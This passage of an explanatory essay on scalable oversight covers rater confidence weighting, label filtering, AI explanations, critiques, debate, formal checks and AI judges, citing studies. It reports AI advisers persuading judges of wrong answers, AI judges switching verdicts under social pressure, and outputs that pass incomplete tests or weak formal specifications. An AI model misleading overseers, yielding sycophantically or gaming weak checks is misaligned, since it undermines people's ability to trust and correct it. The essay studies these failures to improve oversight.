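| By corrected confidence | 60 × 0.4 = 24 | 40 × 0.2 = 8 | 1.10 |

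With equal weights, the reward model learns to score A higher. Weighting by stated confidence reverses this, because each wrong label counts three times as much as each correct one. Under this method, wrong labels from raters with a strong illusion of understanding do the most harm, while those from raters who admit to guessing do little.

The last row assumes that the developer has checked these raters on items with known answers. Their labels were right 60% of the time when they reported 95% confidence, and 70% of the time when they reported 65%. The developer uses these measured accuracies in place of c. If the known items were mostly about capital cities, the correction might leave B's weight unchanged.

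Wang and colleagues tested this loss on real labels in HelpSteer2-Preference, with weights of 1, 2 and 3 for "slightly better", "better" and "much better". Weighting raised the reward model's score on RewardBench from 91.5% to 92.7%, but lowered its score on the reasoning section, which pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one, from 97.9% to 96.0%. When they started from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings, weighting improved both scores.

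These weights measure how much better a rater thinks an answer is, not how sure she is, since she can be certain that A is slightly better. The weights may also reflect raters' habits. In HelpSteer3-Preference, raters from one contractor gave strong judgments more often, while those from another hedged more. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first contractor may have trained its raters to be decisive, though the two groups also worked on different prompts.

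Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, checked whether strong preferences in that data are more reproducible. They compared one rater's choice with the others' when the others agreed with each other. That rater agreed with them 96% of the time when their preference was weak and 100% of the time when it was stronger.

The 100% agreement probably comes from the data set's filter, which excludes items on which the three retained ratings differ by more than two points on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero. If two raters prefer B by an average of 2 points and a third prefers A, the item is excluded. Khorasani and colleagues also caution that the result doesn't establish that strength is a calibrated measure of confidence.

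Other methods don't need raters to judge themselves. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) gives more weight to labels on which reliable raters agree. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) keeps the disagreement between raters, so that a 60–40 split trains the model differently from a unanimous vote. Both methods avoid rewarding raters for sounding sure, but neither can detect an illusion that most raters share.

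### Good labels and hard items that disappear

A developer might delete cautious labels instead of giving them less weight. In the example above, a cutoff of 75% confidence would remove all 60 correct labels and leave only the 40 labels for the wrong answer.

Selecting labels by confidence can work if the confidence is informative. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a small AI model labeled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a larger model on the labels. In one comparison, the larger model scored 67.7% when trained on only the 30% of labels the small model was most confident about, 65.9% when trained on all of them, and 64.4% when trained on human labels. But human confidence about causal explanations may be less informative than the small model's confidence was here.

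Filtering by agreement can also remove the best rating. In HelpSteer2-Preference, three to five people rated most pairs, and Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar ratings to remove outliers. Suppose four people prefer answer B, while an immunologist strongly prefers A, the correct answer about vaccines. This procedure would delete the immunologist's rating and keep the pair with B as the winner and no record of the disagreement.

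If raters are more evenly divided, researchers may discard the whole pair. Wang and colleagues removed 10% of tasks because even the three most similar ratings were too far apart, and they excluded the 22% of samples whose average rounded to zero. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between raters rose from 0.489 to 0.878 after all the filtering. Some of the deleted ratings were surely careless, but deleting disagreements raises agreement whether or not the remaining labels are correct.

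Test sets can have the same problem. *BenchPreS* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI models apply a user's stored preferences only when appropriate, includes only items on which all three human labelers agreed. This makes the results easier to interpret but removes borderline cases. If a developer filtered rated explanations of science this way, the reward model would learn mostly from easy items, and a test set filtered the same way wouldn't show how the model handled hard ones.

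A developer could find out what the filters removed by keeping the deleted items and having specialists label a random sample of them. The specialists should also label some items on which the original raters all agreed, since raters who share an illusion would tend to make the same mistakes.

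## Giving raters AI help or automatic checks

Many AI models now give answers that draw on more knowledge than their raters have, and rewording the question won't give a rater the immunology she lacks. Developers can give her help from another AI model, which might explain why an answer is right, list its flaws, or argue against a model that defends it. This help could make her labels more accurate, make her feel that she understands the answer better, or do both, but only more accurate labels improve oversight. If a second explanation makes her more confident in answer B, she is even less likely to look up memory cells.

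The experiments on AI help mostly measured accuracy, and some measured confidence. None tested whether people understood as much as they thought they did, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about the illusion of explanatory depth.

### Explanations and reasoning traces

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Some companies show users the full trace and others show a summary. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much*, tested whether either one helps. They had 559 people use an AI chatbot to solve ten problems in the style of a law school admission test. One group saw only the chatbot's answers. Another read the full trace and could then press a button to see the answer, and a third saw a summary with the answer. The chatbot was right on five of the ten problems.

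| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problems solved | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.289 | 0.342 | 0.296 |

The summaries made people trust the chatbot more and enjoy using it more, but didn't help them solve more problems. Every group's Brier score was worse than 0.25, the score for stating 50% confidence every time. Their confidence also only weakly predicted which answers were right, with an AUC between 0.56 and 0.59.

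The full traces seem to have done harm, but this result is harder to interpret than the finding about summaries. The summary and answer-only groups both used GPT-5. GPT-5's full traces aren't available, so the full-trace group used a different model, gpt-oss-20b. The two models scored the same on the ten problems, but one may have written more misleading text than the other. The full-trace group also had to press a button to see the answer.

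Fernandes and colleagues also found that how much people enjoyed the chatbot, not how much they trusted it, statistically accounted for the link between the traces and overestimation. This fits the idea that people mistake a smooth experience for a good performance, though this kind of statistical link can't prove it.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied a task closer to rating. They recruited five groups of 25 high school graduates. Each participant judged whether an AI's answers to eight hard math, physics and chemistry problems were correct, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Four of the answers were wrong. Participants knew enough science to read an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problems.

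| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| An explanation of why it was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| A summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| The full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

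The last column is the most useful for oversight, because a rater who accepts everything would score zero on it. The one-sided explanation made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against an answer.

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments helped people both accept right answers and reject wrong ones, but their figures don't quite support this. The trace summaries also improved both rates, and people shown the full traces distinguished right from wrong answers just as well as those shown the two-sided arguments. Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the 7-point advantage of two-sided arguments over no explanation amounts to about seven judgments and could easily be due to chance.

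More worryingly, when people said that a full trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and 56% of their judgments were correct. When they said it hadn't helped, they accepted only 36% of the answers, and 67% of their judgments were correct. Part of the reason is that most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so people had some reason to distrust them. But people's feeling that they understood the AI's reasoning was a poor reason to accept its answer. Palod and colleagues also collected confidence ratings, but they compared the explanations by what people accepted rather than by calibration.

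### Critiques

To use critiques, a developer gives a second model the question and the answer and has it write objections. The rater decides which objections are valid and then grades the answer.

An objection can expose a gap that a supporting explanation would hide. An explanation of why B is right would probably say more about antibodies on patrol, which would fit everything the rater had already read in B and give her no reason to doubt it. A critic might instead write, "Many of these antibodies break down. How would the protection last for years?" If she can't answer, she has found a gap in her understanding, much as she would have by trying to explain the mechanism herself, and she knows what to look up.

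In early experiments at OpenAI, AI critiques helped people notice errors. For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked raters to list the flaws in summaries of stories and articles. Some summaries were deliberately misleading, and their writers had recorded the flaw they hid. Raters who saw eight AI critiques found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for raters without help. The critiques didn't lead raters to report many more invalid flaws, as 71% of the flaws they reported were valid, compared with 73% without help. The researchers recorded the flaws raters found and the scores they gave, but not their confidence, so we don't know whether raters who missed the hidden flaw suspected they had.

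McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, compared a critic model called CriticGPT with contractors from the pool that produced training data for ChatGPT. The contractors typically had five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes reviewing each program. CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than they did, but it also reported more bugs that did not exist. Contractors who used CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT alone.

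The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a second person agreed in 24% of cases that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second raters checked "flawless" answers without critiques, they lowered the rating that much for only 6%. This is some of the best evidence that a critic model can find problems that working raters miss. However, the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT flagged, and its critiques may have persuaded some people to give a lower rating. This study didn't measure confidence or calibration either.

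A critic that invents flaws can cause more mistakes than it prevents, even if it catches most of the real ones. Suppose that 10 of 100 answers are wrong, and a critic finds a flaw in 8 of those but also invents one in 18 of the 90 right answers. A rater who believes every critique will reject 18 right answers and accept 2 wrong ones. That makes 20 mistakes, compared with 10 if she had accepted every answer. To do better, she has to tell real flaws from invented ones, which may take the knowledge she lacked in the first place.

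Even a true objection can mislead a rater. A critic could correctly point out that answer A simplifies when it says memory cells make antibodies, because memory cells first turn into plasma cells, which make the antibodies. This hardly matters to the user's question. But if the critic finds nothing wrong with answer B, a rater who can't tell a quibble from a serious error might switch from A to B.

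AI critics can also fail to point out flaws. Saunders and colleagues found that models were better at recognizing a poor answer than at explaining what was wrong with it, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models.

Telling raters what to check may not be enough. In the study where freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each of GPT-4's answers, Recchia and colleagues also gave half of them a list of AI-written questions to investigate, such as the exact meaning of a word in Lojban. Experts thought that, for each wrong answer, at least one question on the list was likely to lead a layperson toward the truth. But participants with the lists did no better than those without them. Designs that split an answer into claims may have the same problem, because a rater can have the right question and still be unable to resolve it.

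A developer could have another model review the critiques. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 32 people, most of whom had worked full-time as data annotators. On a difficult English test, they got 34% of the questions right by themselves, 59% when they compared two AI answers, and 67% when they also had AI critiques of those answers. With critiques of the critiques, accuracy fell to 64%, while average confidence rose from 3.77 to 3.80 out of 5. These small changes are weak evidence that more layers make people overconfident. The researchers reported confidence at each stage, but not how well it matched accuracy.

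Giving every rater the same critique could also create agreement that looks like independent confirmation. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who had read the same AI critique of a scientific paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. Its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With only four people, the closer agreement could be chance, but a developer who relies on agreement should know whether the raters read the same critique.

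### Debate

In a debate, two copies of a model defend different answers to the same question. Each writes an argument, reads the other's and replies, usually for about three rounds, and a judge then decides which answer is right. Supporters hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for an answer they assign, which is right half the time.

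In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had people judge answers about stories they hadn't read. The judges were more accurate and had better Brier scores with a debate than with a single adviser. They were even somewhat underconfident. This is encouraging, but the judges knew they hadn't read the story, while a rater who reads all of answer B has no such reminder of what she is missing.

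In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge factual claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. Half of the participants were skeptical of mainstream views about the disease. Debates raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate also produced a better Brier score (0.231 compared with 0.335), though people were overconfident in both cases.

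The single adviser was often very persuasive when wrong. Judges gave up the right answer in about half of the 140 sessions where they started with it and the adviser argued for the wrong one. In a debate, judges would still see the persuasive wrong argument, but they could also see a reply to it.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger study, with 507 people as judges and Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater. The questions covered unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, and the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken view. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, but went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser.

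Some of the improvement may not be due to the arguments. There were two possible answers, so people who started at 41.3% would have moved closer to 50% if they had guessed again, whereas the adviser group was already near 50%. The final accuracy of 57.6% is also not far above guessing.

Carro and colleagues pooled the judges from two of their debate conditions and found that 61.3% of all judgments were right, compared with 74.0% of those made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. A developer could therefore get more accurate labels by keeping only the confident ones, at least on questions like these.

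But arguments for both sides don't always improve calibration. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people answered questions about law, surgery and Lojban with the help of a chatbot that was usually right. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. Their overall accuracy was similar to the other half's, and they did better on the questions the chatbot got wrong, but their Brier score was worse (0.376 compared with 0.329).

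This is probably because people who hadn't read both arguments were more willing to trust the chatbot. It was right on three questions out of four, so trusting it usually led them to the right answer. People can therefore get a good calibration score by trusting a reliable model without understanding anything it says, but their score would get worse if the model became less reliable.

Style can also influence the verdict in a debate. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) found in an experiment with 369 people that persuasive presentation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used it, whether or not that side was right.

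### Checks that don't require following the reasoning

For some tasks, a rater doesn't need to follow the AI's reasoning. A developer can test a program the AI wrote by running it on inputs with known correct outputs. For mathematics, a model can write its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a proof checker checks whether every step follows from the rules. These results don't depend on whether a rater feels they understand the program or the proof.

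A person still has to decide whether an automatic check tests for what the user wanted. Liu and colleagues note that incomplete checks can accept outputs that fail the intended task.

One of the programs in the study by McAleese and colleagues shows how this can happen. The user wanted a function that opens files only if they are inside the folder "/safedir". The program checked whether the file's full path started with those characters. Suppose the tests are:

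- "/safedir/notes.txt", which the program should open
- "/home/notes.txt", which it should refuse

The program passes both tests. But it would also open "/safedir2/notes.txt", which is in a different folder whose name starts the same way. CriticGPT pointed out this kind of weakness. Someone who had seen only the test results would have had no reason to suspect it.

Proofs have the same problem, because a checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement but not that the statement is the right one. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list, and the formal statement says only that each item in the output must be no larger than the next:

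output₁ ≤ output₂ ≤ … ≤ outputₙ

A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and a model could give a valid proof that it does. The statement also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input.

People may overestimate how well they understand a set of tests or a formal statement, as they do with other explanations. Nobody seems to have measured this in raters, but a developer could check it easily. Before a rater approves the file tests, the developer could ask whether a program that passed them might still open "/safedir2/notes.txt". A rater who says no has misunderstood what the tests can rule out.

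Automatic checks cover only some of the answers people rate. A program can confirm that a quotation about vaccines appears on a WHO page, but no simple test can determine whether an answer correctly explains why a vaccine's protection lasts.

### Replacing the rater with an AI judge

Developers could avoid human illusions by having an AI model choose the better answer, as many already do. AI judges are sometimes more accurate than people. Rahman and colleagues gave AI judges descriptions of people with different backgrounds and beliefs. After debates, these judges were 78.5% accurate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

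But help that makes one AI judge more accurate can make another less accurate. When Carro and colleagues showed debates to AI judges without giving them any prior belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A developer would have to test each kind of help with the particular judge that will use it.

Wu tested whether fifteen AI models would notice a false account of their own choice, as in the experiment where people justified answers they had rejected. Each model compared two answers and gave its reasons. Wu then calmly congratulated it on choosing the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false account in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%.

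People failed to report 91% of swaps, so the models look much better, but they could still see what they had written earlier. When Wu had them first state only their choice, without reasons, four of the fifteen accepted the false account significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly every false account.

Social pressure was a more general problem. In another condition, Wu described the model's choice correctly but pressed it to switch. Of the thirteen models with usable results, the median switched 91.4% of the time. Some models that had firmly corrected a false account of their choice abandoned the same choice under pressure.

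Developers who use AI judges usually ask for a verdict once and don't argue with it, so these rates don't measure how many ordinary labels would be wrong. Several of the models are also well behind the current best. But the results are a good reason not to take an AI judge's explanation of its verdict as proof that the verdict is stable. Wu also warns against treating these judges as a straightforward replacement for people.

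An AI judge may also have learned from human ratings. If those raters preferred answers like B, the judge may prefer them too.
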